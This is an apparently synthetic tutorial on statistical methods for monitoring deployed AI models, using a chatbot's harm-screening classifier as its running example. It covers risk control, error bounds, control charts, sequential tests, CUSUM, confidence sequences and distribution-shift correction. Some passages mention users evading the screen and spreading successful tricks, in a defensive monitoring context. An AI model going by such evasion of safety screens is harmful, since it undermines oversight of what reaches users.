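# Statistical tools for AI reliability: detecting distribution shift, controlling risk, bounding error rates and monitoring models in use

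## What has to be known about a model in use

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before release, its developers test it on examples kept out of training and count its mistakes. The count covers only those examples. Once in use, the model receives cases from other people, other places and later months, and nobody checks most of its outputs. Whoever is responsible for the model needs to know how often it errs, whether the data have changed since the test, where to set any score threshold that triggers an action, and when the evidence of trouble is strong enough to step in.

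Statisticians have built tools for such questions since the 1920s, but practice with AI systems is unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, drew on three workshops and a literature review to list the gaps in monitoring after release, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods. The questions are also easy to confuse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a change in the data and a fall in performance need separate tests, because a change in the data may not harm performance.

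### A screen for harmful answers

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and uses a second model, the screen, to check its answers. The screen gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 before the user sees it, with higher scores for answers that look more harmful. The company blocks every answer whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, and a threshold of 0 makes the chatbot useless because it blocks everything. The company will tolerate missing up to 5% of harmful answers. It has 1,000 answers that human reviewers labelled harmful, and after launch it gets more labels from audits, in which reviewers read a sample of the traffic.

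*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses a real version of this problem. The guard is a general-purpose language model without a usable score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The method instead searches over wordings of the guard's instructions for a prompt that provably keeps the rate of missed attacks under the limit and lets through as many harmless queries as possible.

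A loss is a number that measures how bad one output was. In the example, a harmful answer has loss 1 if it gets through and loss 0 if the screen blocks it. The risk is the expected loss on a stated population of cases. Here the population is all the harmful answers that the chatbot will produce, so the risk is the miss rate. Losses can also take values between these, but they need an upper bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that without an upper bound or further assumptions, we cannot tell from any sample how far the observed average lies from the true one. For example, an answer that turns up once in a million cases with a loss of ten million would add 10 to the risk, but a sample of a thousand cases would almost certainly not include it.

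The company can observe the share of its 1,000 labelled answers that the screen misses at a given threshold, but nobody observes the risk itself. These answers are its calibration set, the labelled cases that are kept out of training and used to choose the threshold.

### What 1,000 cases can guarantee

Suppose the company sets the threshold at the 50th lowest score in the calibration set, so that the screen misses 49 of the 1,000 harmful answers. If nothing distinguishes a new harmful answer from those 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001. The screen misses it only if it ranks among the lowest 50, which has a probability of 50/1,001, or 4.995%, just under the limit. Allowing one more miss in the calibration set would raise the probability to 51/1,001, which is above the limit.

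The phrase "nothing distinguishes it" means that the cases are assumed to be exchangeable: their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives other examples, such as drawing without replacement from a finite collection. If the company shuffles an archive of 5,000 harmful answers and labels the first 1,000, the other 4,000 are exchangeable with them, although not independent of them. If it instead collects the 1,000 in spring and runs the screen in autumn, after users have found new ways to get harmful answers from the chatbot, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the 4.995% figure no longer holds.

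Even where the assumption holds, 4.995% is an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn, and it drew only one. With independent draws, the true miss rate of the resulting threshold varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and for some 48% of sets it lies above 5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, who prove the average guarantee for a wide class of losses, show the same scatter on medical images. They calibrated a model that marks polyps in pictures of the gut, with 1,000 images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp area missed, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 points. The average kept to the limit, but a spread that wide, around a mean that close, puts something like four splits in ten above it. (Some of the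 spread comes from measuring the result on only 781 images.)

A company that has to answer for its one threshold may want more. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, ask that the risk be at or below the limit $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set:

$$P(R \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The quantity $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. For the screen, with $\alpha$ = 5% and a confidence level of 90%, an exact binomial calculation permits 40 misses among the 1,000 instead of 49. The stricter guarantee therefore requires a lower threshold, which blocks more harmless answers. It also requires independent draws, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability.

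*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a procedure meets a guarantee of 5% average error but fails on nearly every case for 5% of calibration sets and on almost none for the rest. This can happen with more elaborate procedures that reuse the training data, but not with a simple threshold chosen on 1,000 independent cases, because its miss rate stays within a point or two of the average.

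Both kinds of guarantee are also marginal, meaning that they hold on average over all cases and may fail within a subgroup. Suppose nine in ten harmful answers are in English, where the screen misses 3%, and one in ten is in Spanish, where it misses 13%. The overall miss rate is 4%, which is within the limit, but the rate for Spanish is far above it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a starker example, in which a method that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10% meets a 90% target.

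### Two meanings of calibration

Risk control, which means choosing a threshold that provably keeps risk under a limit, differs from probability calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a model scores answers for harm. Of 100 answers with score 0.9, 90 are harmful; of 1,000 with score 0.1, 100 are harmful; and all others score 0 and are harmless. These scores are perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.5 misses 100 of the 190 harmful answers, or 53%. Halving every score would make the probabilities wrong, but a threshold chosen by counting misses on labelled cases would still block the same answers. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the difference in email filtering, where the language models' scores took only 10 or 11 distinct values. Two standard calibration methods, temperature scaling and isotonic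 regression, left the filter's decisions exactly as they were with the raw threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4, risk control cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was tested on and the one it now runs on. Here $x$ is the text of an answer and $y$ is its label, harmful or harmless.

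In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the relation between inputs and labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, if the chatbot launches in Mexico, far more of its answers will be in Spanish, but the same texts will still count as harmful.

In a label shift, the label frequencies, $P(y)$, change, while the distribution of cases within each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, more people might ask for dangerous things after a news event, raising harmful answers from 1% of traffic to 3%.

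In a concept shift, the relation $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose the company decides that advice on children's medicine doses now counts as harmful if it doesn't refer the reader to a doctor. The screen gives such advice the same low score as before and passes it, which is now a miss. Comparing old and new texts cannot reveal this change, because the texts are the same.

Shifts that are equally visible in the data can affect the risk differently. Suppose the Spanish share of harmful answers rises from 10% to 40%. If the screen misses 3% of harmful answers in English and 13% in Spanish, the overall miss rate rises from 4% to 7% and breaks the limit. If it misses 4% in both languages, the same shift leaves the rate at 4%. The label shift does not change the miss rate, because that rate is calculated only over harmful answers, but it triples the number of misses, from 40 to 120 in every 100,000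 answers. A company that cares about how many harmful answers reach its users should therefore define its risk over all answers from the start.

Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a label shift that leaves the overall error rate unchanged. Two classes of points form round clouds centred four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. A line midway between the clouds misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate is about 2.3% whatever the mix. They add that real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. For example, a flu season changes how many patients are ill, and a mutation in the virus may change the symptoms at the same time. To decide when to raise an alarm, they therefore sort shifts into benign and harmful, where a harmful shift raises the risk by more than a stated tolerance.

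An alarm can be false or late. The false alarm rate is the probability that a monitor ever raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. This probability grows with repeated testing. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, independently from week to week, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Detection delay is the number of cases, or the time, between a harmful change and the alarm. Suppose the miss rate jumps from 4% to 7% and the monitor needs 300 newly labelled harmful answers to detect the change. Those answers would include about 21 misses instead of the usual 12. If audits find ten harmful answers a day and each label takes a week, the delay is 37 days. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

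### Why labels are scarce

Most of those 37 days are spent waiting for labels. The chatbot produces hundreds of thousands of answers and the screen scores them all, but the loss on an answer is known only after a person has read it. When 1% of answers are harmful, reviewers must read an average of 1,000 random answers to find ten harmful ones, and 2,500 to find one that the screen missed. Collecting a calibration set of 1,000 harmful answers this way would mean reading about 100,000. If reviewers instead take harmful answers from user complaints, or have staff provoke them, nothing ensures that those answers are exchangeable with the ones the screen will score in use.

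In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues note that investigators check only a small set of transactions promptly, while customers' habits and fraudsters' methods keep changing. Dal Pozzolo explains in related work that labels for the great majority of transactions arrive only several days later, once customers have had time to report charges they did not make. In that work's experiments, training one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on the late labels, then combining the two, worked better than treating all labels alike.

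*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives each case a waiting time for its label and a marker for whether the label ever comes. If it never comes, the waiting time is infinite. The company knows from the start which answers will get a label if the labels come from audits, but not if they come from user complaints. An answer with no complaint may have been harmless, or it may be that nobody has complained yet.

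Delayed labels can bias an estimate as well as postpone it if the length of the delay depends on what the label will be. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which allows for human audits that return in batches or through a queue, has to assume that the delay is independent of the outcome, given what was known when someone requested the audit. This could easily be false for the screen. Reviewers settle a blatant case in minutes but send a borderline one to a second reader, and the screen tends to miss borderline cases. The miss rate calculated from the labels returned in the first week would then be too low.

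The worst kind of label is one that exists only for cases on which the model, or someone before it, acted in a certain way. Suppose users appeal when the screen blocks an answer, and reviewers read only the appeals. The reviewers can find only harmful answers that the screen caught, so the measured miss rate is zero however many others got through. This is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces it to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others and illustrates it with small loans. If a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer had refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, there was no loan to record. The uncertainty about the model's performance grows in proportion to the share of applicants in the second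 group, and reviewing old files more closely does not reduce it. The company with the screen has an easier problem, because it can still send its reviewers a random sample of the answers that the screen let through.

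## 1924 to 1971: Bounds, control charts and sequential tests

Most of the statistical methods such a company needs are older than machine learning. Telephone engineers, wartime inspectors and a few probabilists developed them between 1924 and 1971, and the newer methods for AI still depend on their formulas.

### Bounds from a fixed sample

Suppose the company has chosen a threshold and then draws a fresh random sample of 1,000 harmful answers, of which the screen misses 30. The observed miss rate is 3%, but the true rate may be higher, and the company wants to know whether it can certify that the true rate is within the 5% limit.

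Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial*, showed how to put limits around an observed proportion so that the limits are right in a specified share of repeated samples. The upper limit comes from elimination. Take a candidate miss rate and work out how often a sample of 1,000 would contain 30 misses or fewer if that rate were the true one. If the answer is less than 5% of the time, discard the candidate. The upper bound $p_U$ is where the discarding begins. With $k$ misses among $n$ cases and a permitted error of $\delta$, it solves

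$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

For 30 misses in 1,000 and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is about 4.05%. If the true rate were 5%, only about one sample in 800 would have 30 or fewer misses, so the company can certify its limit with some margin.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to be misses. Under these assumptions the bound is exact, meaning that the confidence never falls below the stated 95%. Some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), which adds that the binomial distribution is often an accurate description of the data and not merely an approximation. Because misses come in whole numbers, the method usually cannot achieve exactly 95% confidence, so it provides more, which makes the interval somewhat wider.

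Not every loss is a yes or a no, though. Reviewers might grade a missed answer 1 if it contains a working recipe and 0.3 if it only hints at one. No binomial formula covers such losses. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, found a bound that needs only independence and a known range. For $n$ losses between 0 and 1 with observed average $\hat R$ and true risk $R$,

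$$P(R-\hat R\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 cases and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is 3.87 percentage points, whatever the data. Adding this to the observed 3% gives an upper bound of about 6.9%, so the company can no longer certify 5%.

Both bounds are correct and use the same 30 misses, but Hoeffding's is much wider because it has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1. In the most spread-out case, half the losses are 0 and half are 1, and the standard deviation of a single loss is 0.5. For a yes-or-no loss with a rate of 3% it is only 0.17, but the formula ignores this. (Hoeffding also derived versions that use the mean or the variance.) At a limit of 5%, the exact method permits 38 misses in 1,000 and Hoeffding's simple formula permits 11. To meet that limit with Hoeffding's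 formula at a 3% miss rate, the company would have to label about 3,750 answers instead of 1,000. There is no reason to do this when the loss is yes or no, because the exact method is available. For graded losses, Hoeffding's formula was close to the best available for a long time. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, writes that nobody improved the inequalities until 1995. The betting methods of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) later gave much tighter bounds that adapt to the variance.

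### Watching a stream

A bound describes one sample, but a factory produces goods every day, and the share of defects rises and falls even when nothing is wrong. If the foreman adjusts the machines after every bad batch, the adjustments add variation. As a remedy, Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, proposed a form of inspection report that would indicate whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. He described it in a memo of May 1924, whose text Hunter reprints in *The First Control Chart*. According to Wheeler (2024), in *A History of the Chart for Individual Values*, the memo's example was what engineers now call a p-chart, a chart of proportions.

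To draw one, the inspector estimates the usual defect rate $\bar p$ from a period when the process was stable, plots the rate in each new batch of $n$ items, and looks for a cause only when a point falls outside

$$\bar p\pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of a batch's defect rate. It is usually written as sigma, which gives the "three-sigma rule" its name. Suppose the screen's usual miss rate is 4% and audits find ten harmful answers a day, so a batch of 100 takes ten days. The expected number of misses is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.96, so the upper limit is 9.9 and ten or more misses trigger an alarm.

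If the counts followed a normal distribution, a point would cross the upper limit by chance about once in 740 batches. But small counts have a lopsided distribution, so the screen's count crosses the limit by chance about once in 146 batches, or once in four years. Quality engineers call the average number of points up to an alarm the average run length. They want it to be long while the process is sound and short once it has changed. If the miss rate rises to 7%, each batch has a 16% chance of reaching ten misses, so the average run length drops to about six batches, or two months.

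The two-month delay is long because each point on the chart uses data from only one batch. Five batches in a row with seven or eight misses each would convince most people that something had happened, but none of the five crosses the limit. To detect the change sooner, a method has to combine evidence across batches.

### Wald's test

Sequential testing came out of the Second World War. The US Navy wanted to know whether inspectors who saw very many or very few defects early in a test could stop before reaching the planned sample size. As *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America in the Second World War* recounts, the problem went to Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, who passed it to their senior colleague Abraham Wald. Wald's theory first appeared in a restricted report in 1943. The public version, *Sequential Tests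 of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), defines a sequential test as a rule that, after each observation, accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or requires another observation.

Wald's rule compares two fully specified hypotheses. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ under the first and $f_1(x)$ its probability under the second. After $n$ independent observations the likelihood ratio is

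$$\lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}.$$

The inspector continues sampling while $\lambda_n$ lies between a lower threshold $A$ and an upper threshold $B$. The inspector accepts the first hypothesis if $\lambda_n$ is at or below $A$, and the second if it is at or above $B$. Setting $A=\beta/(1-\alpha)$ and $B=(1-\beta)/\alpha$ makes the probability of wrongly accepting the second hypothesis about $\alpha$ and that of wrongly accepting the first about $\beta$.

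If the hypotheses are miss rates of 4% and 7%, and both error probabilities are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Each miss multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7/4, or 1.75, and each harmful answer that the screen catches multiplies it by 93/96, or about 0.97. Six misses in a row at the start would end the test in favor of the 7% rate, and 93 catches in a row at the start would end it in favor of the 4% rate.

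The thresholds work because any run of observations that ends with the ratio at 19 or above is at least 19 times as probable under 7% as under 4%. All such runs together have a probability of at most 1 under 7%, so their probability under 4% is at most 1/19. This holds however the ratio moves before the run ends. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* also gives approximate formulas for the average number of observations. For the screen, the average is about 330 if the true rate is 4% and 275 if it is 7%, while a test with a fixed sample size needs roughly 600 for the same error probabilities.

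Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. This result applies only at the two rates named in advance. If the screen's true miss rate were about 5.4%, the ratio would drift toward neither hypothesis, and the test would take almost 500 answers on average. With stricter error limits, the average at a rate between the two hypotheses can exceed the sample size of a fixed-sample test.

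### CUSUM and the price of a quick alarm

Wald's test decides between two states, each assumed to have held from the start. A monitor has to catch a change from one to the other at an unknown time. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, adapted the idea in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, but never lets the total fall below zero:

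$$W_n=\max\!\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right),\qquad W_0=0.$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold. The procedure works like Wald's test restarted every time the evidence favours the old state, so a long good spell does not delay the detection of a later change.

If the company updates the total once a day, after ten harmful answers, a day with $k$ misses changes it by $0.591k-0.317$. A day without a miss lowers the total by about a third of a point, one miss raises it by a quarter, and two raise it by almost nine tenths. Here are ten days with a threshold of 4.4:

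| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in ten | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total $W$ | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.73 | 4.01 | 4.87 |

The alarm comes on day 10. A Shewhart chart with one point a day would have needed three misses on a single day, and none of the ten days had that many. A jump this large (12 misses in the last 70 answers) would also soon show on a chart with bigger batches. Bourazas explains in lecture notes on process control that accumulating results helps with detecting small, lasting changes. With the threshold at 4.4, standard approximations give a false alarm about once in four years, as with the chart of 100-answer batches. They give an average of about 40 days to detect a rise from 4% to 7%, compared with about 60 for that chart.

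Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, asked what the best possible trade between the two would be. Let $T$ be the time of the alarm and $\tau$ the time of the change. An average delay is hard to define when nobody knows how likely each $\tau$ is, so Lorden took the worst case twice over: the worst moment for the change, and the least favourable data before it. The problem is to minimise

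$$\sup_{\tau}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;E_\tau\!\left[(T-\tau)^+\mid\text{data up to }\tau\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\infty[T]\ge\gamma.$$

Here $E_\tau$ is the average when the change comes at $\tau$, $E_\infty$ is the average when it never comes, and "ess sup" is the maximum over possible past data, ignoring sets of probability zero. Under the constraint, false alarms must be at least $\gamma$ apart on average. For CUSUM, the worst past leaves the total at zero when the change happens, and the 40 days above are counted from that point.

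Lorden proved that as $\gamma$ grows, the smallest achievable worst-case delay grows like $\ln\gamma/D$, where $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change, and that CUSUM attains this rate. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any finite $\gamma$, as *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* recounts. Because of the logarithm, the delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. For the screen, $D$ is about 0.096 a day, so going from one false alarm in four years to one in eight adds only about a week of delay. But a small change has a tiny $D$, so even the best alarm rule takes a long time to detect it.

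*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of this theory, uses "false alarm rate" to mean the reciprocal of the average time to a false alarm. This report defined it earlier as the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM's rate under that definition is 100%, because it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough without a change.

### Bounds that hold at all times

Keeping a monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, however long it runs, requires a different kind of mathematics. The French mathematician Jean Ville had already published it in 1939, while studying randomness rather than inspection. Richard von Mises had tried to define a random sequence as one in which no rule for selecting trials could change the long-run frequency of an event. Ville found that this definition allowed sequences with patterns that probability theory rules out, and proposed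 the stricter requirement that no betting strategy should make a gambler indefinitely rich.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The capital of a gambler who makes only fair bets is one, and if the gambler cannot borrow, it is never negative. Ville's inequality says that for a nonnegative martingale $M_t$ that starts at 1,

$$P\!\left(\sup_{t}M_t\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le\alpha.$$

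A gambler who enters a fair casino with \$1 has at most a 5% chance of *ever* holding \$20, no matter how they bet or how long they play.

LibreTexts' *The Kolmogorov Inequalities* gives a short proof. Suppose the gambler goes home on reaching \$20 or at closing time, whichever comes first. Stopping early does not make fair bets favourable, so the expected capital on leaving is still \$1. If the chance of leaving with \$20 or more were above 5%, those cases alone would bring the average above \$1. The 5% bound holds however late closing time is, so it also holds if play never ends.

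If the first hypothesis is true, Wald's likelihood ratio $\lambda_n$ behaves like the wealth of such a gambler, because it is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. Wald had built his theory from scratch without the concept of a martingale, and Joseph Doob noticed the connection, according to *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985* (Lai, 2009).

Bets can also produce an interval. Ville described a suitable strategy in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, which Glenn Shafer translated in 2009. Suppose somebody maintains that the screen's miss rate is $p$ and offers fair odds on that basis. After $r$ misses in $n$ answers, the gambler stakes the fraction $(r+1)/(n+2)$ of the capital on another miss and the rest on a catch. The capital after $n$ answers is then

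$$\frac{r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!}\;p^{-r}(1-p)^{-(n-r)}.$$

With one such gambler for every possible $p$, we can keep the values of $p$ whose gambler has never reached \$20. The gambler who bets against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate is never thrown out.

Such a series of intervals is a confidence sequence. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and Robbins and others developed it over the following years, a lineage that Ramdas (2025) traces in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*. Its guarantee is

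$$P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for all }n\ge1)\ge1-\alpha,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value and $C_n$ the interval after $n$ cases. For an ordinary interval the words "for all $n$" are missing, and they make a great difference. Anyone who recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every new case will, sooner or later, get one that excludes the truth.

The stronger promise requires a wider interval. After 30 misses in 1,000 answers, the interval from Ville's strategy runs from 1.4% to 5.5%, a little less than twice as wide as the ordinary two-sided interval of Clopper and Pearson, which runs from 2.0% to 4.3%. *Nonparametric Confidence Sequences* reports a similar widening for a modern construction, which stays within a factor of two of the usual approximate interval over a very wide range of sample sizes. The gambler who bets against a 5% miss rate has turned \$1 into only \$1.79 by this point,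 so the company could not certify 5% yet. But it could keep labelling, check the interval after every answer, and stop when the upper end fell below 5%, which would happen after about 1,550 answers if the miss rate held steady at 3%. Stopping this way would void the ordinary interval's guarantee.

A second drawback, more important for monitoring, is that early losses delay detection. If the rate stays at 4% for a year, a gambler who bets on 7% against 4% is left with a minute fraction of a cent. If the rate then rises to 7%, the gambler has to win all of that back before reaching \$20, which takes about eleven months on average. CUSUM needs 40 days because its floor at zero stops losses from building up, but the floor also means that Ville's guarantee does not hold for it.

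### The factory and the chatbot

Shewhart, Wald and Page could take several things for granted that the company with the screen cannot.

Factories could often treat the distribution in the good state as known, because they had long records of it. The company has only an estimate. If it measured a 4% miss rate on 1,000 answers, the true rate at launch might well have been 5%, and the CUSUM above would then raise a false alarm about every seven months. The distribution in the bad state is even harder to specify, since few people can say in advance what a failing screen will look like. This is tolerable for yes-or-no losses, because one number describes the whole distribution and the company can pick the smallest rise it cares about. For graded losses, later theory relaxed the need to specify the bad state. *Non-Parametric Quickest Detection of a Change in the Mean of an Observation Sequence*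 (2021) assumes only that the losses after the change are bounded, but its optimal test still needs the distribution before the change.

The assumption that fails most plainly for a chatbot is that the process is stable. A control chart assumes that a well-run machine produces the same distribution every day, so any departure has a cause worth finding. A chatbot's traffic keeps changing, often without harm. Some users also try to get past inspection, a problem that inspectors of telephone parts did not face. Nor are the cases independent, since a successful trick can spread on a forum and fill the sample with near copies. If the 1,000 answers consist of 100 tricks with ten copies each, the 30 misses amount to 3 misses in 100 independent cases, and the exact upper bound is 7.6% instead of 4.05%.

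All of these methods measure time by the number of items inspected. A factory inspector could usually test a part as soon as it came off the line, but the company's 40 days start only when labels begin to come back. If audits found a hundred harmful answers a day instead of ten, the same CUSUM would need about four days. The company has the text of the answers and their scores immediately.

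## 2000 to 2019: Kinds of distribution shift and tests for them

Between 2000 and 2019, machine learning researchers worked out how much a company can learn from texts and scores before the labels arrive. That depends on what has stayed the same since the test, so they first had to distinguish the ways data can change.

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collected the early work. Amos Storkey's opening chapter lists six kinds of shift. Two are covariate shift and "prior probability shift", now usually called label shift. Sample selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the sample depends on its label. Imbalanced data is a shift that developers create on purpose, by discarding common cases so that rare ones make up more of the training set. In a domain shift, the measurement changes, as when inflation alters what a sum of money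 is worth. In a source component shift, the share of the data that comes from each source changes.

### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, old labelled cases can still give the new risk. Let $p(x)$ be the density of inputs in the test, $q(x)$ the density in use, and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss. Since $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed, we can multiply and divide by $p(x)$:

$$R_q=\iint \ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,q(x)\,dy\,dx=\iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dy\,dx=E_p\big[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big].$$

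The weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ measures how much more common an input has become. It is defined only if the test included every kind of input that now occurs.

In the shift from the first section, the Spanish share of harmful answers rises from 10% to 40%. Each Spanish answer therefore gets weight 40/10 = 4 and each English answer 60/90 = 0.67. If the 1,000 calibration answers contain 27 English misses and 13 Spanish ones, the reweighted miss rate is (27 × 0.67 + 13 × 4)/1,000 = 7%. This is the correct rate after the shift, and calculating it requires no new labels.

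Now suppose only ten of the 1,000 answers were Spanish. Each has a weight of 40, so each Spanish miss adds four percentage points to the estimate. The English answers together add about 1.8 points, so the estimate is about 1.8% with no Spanish misses, 5.8% with one and 9.8% with two. The true rate is still 7%, but a quarter of such samples contain no Spanish misses and would lead the company to report less than 2%. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the average squared weight. It is 500 in the first example and 61 in the second. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) point out simple cases in which weighting fails, and their guarantees for unbounded weights require the average squared weight to be finite.

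The method entered machine learning as a way to train models. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that the density ratio is the best weight for large samples if the model is too simple to fit the truth everywhere. If the model can represent the truth, unweighted training is best. For cases in between, Kanamori and Shimodaira, in their chapter in the 2009 book, raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. When they fitted a straight line to 100 points from a cubic curve, their criterion for selecting the power gave 0.56.

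Storkey doubted that covariate shift calls for any change in modelling. For example, a person's risk of lung cancer, given their smoking habits, does not depend on how many other people smoke. On this view, weighting only saves computation, by letting a simple model concentrate on the region that matters. The objection is fair for training, but it does not apply to using weights to estimate a model's risk (its expected loss), because even a perfect model can err more often on a harder mix of cases.

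A harder problem is finding the weights. Languages are easy to count, but nobody can write down the density of all possible texts. A common workaround trains a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and converts its probabilities into ratios. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that nothing guarantees that such weights are right, and Shai Ben-David's chapter in the 2009 book argues that no finite sample can give reliable ratios without restrictions on the possible distributions. (Weighted conformal prediction, which applies the same weights to the choice of a threshold, inherits this difficulty.)

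### When only the label frequencies change

Lipton and colleagues imagine a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, collected in August, 0.1% of patients have the disease, but in January the model flags 5% of patients. This change is presumably a label shift. That assumption is natural when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

The true share of patients with pneumonia need not be 5%, since the model makes mistakes. But its error rates within each class have not changed, so the share can be calculated. Suppose the screen flags 96% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. When 1% of answers were harmful, it flagged 2.94% of the traffic. Now it flags 4.82%. If $\pi$ is the new harmful share, then

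$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0482\\0.9518\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.96&0.02\\0.04&0.98\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\pi\\1-\pi\end{pmatrix},\qquad \pi=\frac{0.0482-0.02}{0.96-0.02}=3\%.$$

The harmful share tripled, but the flagged share rose by less than two thirds. Inverting the square matrix, which is the screen's confusion matrix, corrects for the screen's errors. The ratios 3/1 and 97/99 can then serve as importance weights for harmful and harmless cases.

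The screen can be inaccurate, but it has to flag the two classes at different rates. With 10,000 unlabelled answers, the standard error of the estimate above is about 0.23 percentage points. If a poor screen flagged 30% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones, the denominator would be 0.10 instead of 0.94, and the standard error would be 4 percentage points, more than the quantity being estimated. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound for any number of classes that likewise grows without limit as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

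A false assumption is harder to notice. If the share of harmful answers stays at 1% but a new topic makes the screen flag 2.5% of harmless answers instead of 2%, the same formula incorrectly gives a harmful share of 1.5%.

The confusion-matrix method was already standard when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an alternative that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. It is an instance of the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them:

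1. Start with the old class shares.
2. Multiply each case's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's current share to its old share, then rescale so that the case's probabilities add up to 1.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new cases. These averages are the new shares.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the shares stop changing.

With "flagged" and "not flagged" as the screen's only two scores, a flagged answer in the old data was harmful with probability 33% and an unflagged one with probability 0.04%. On the new traffic, successive estimates of the harmful share rise from 1% to 1.6%, 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.8%, and settle at 3%. With finer scores, the correction also changes individual decisions. An answer with a 25% probability of being harmful under the old shares has a probability of about 50% under the new ones.

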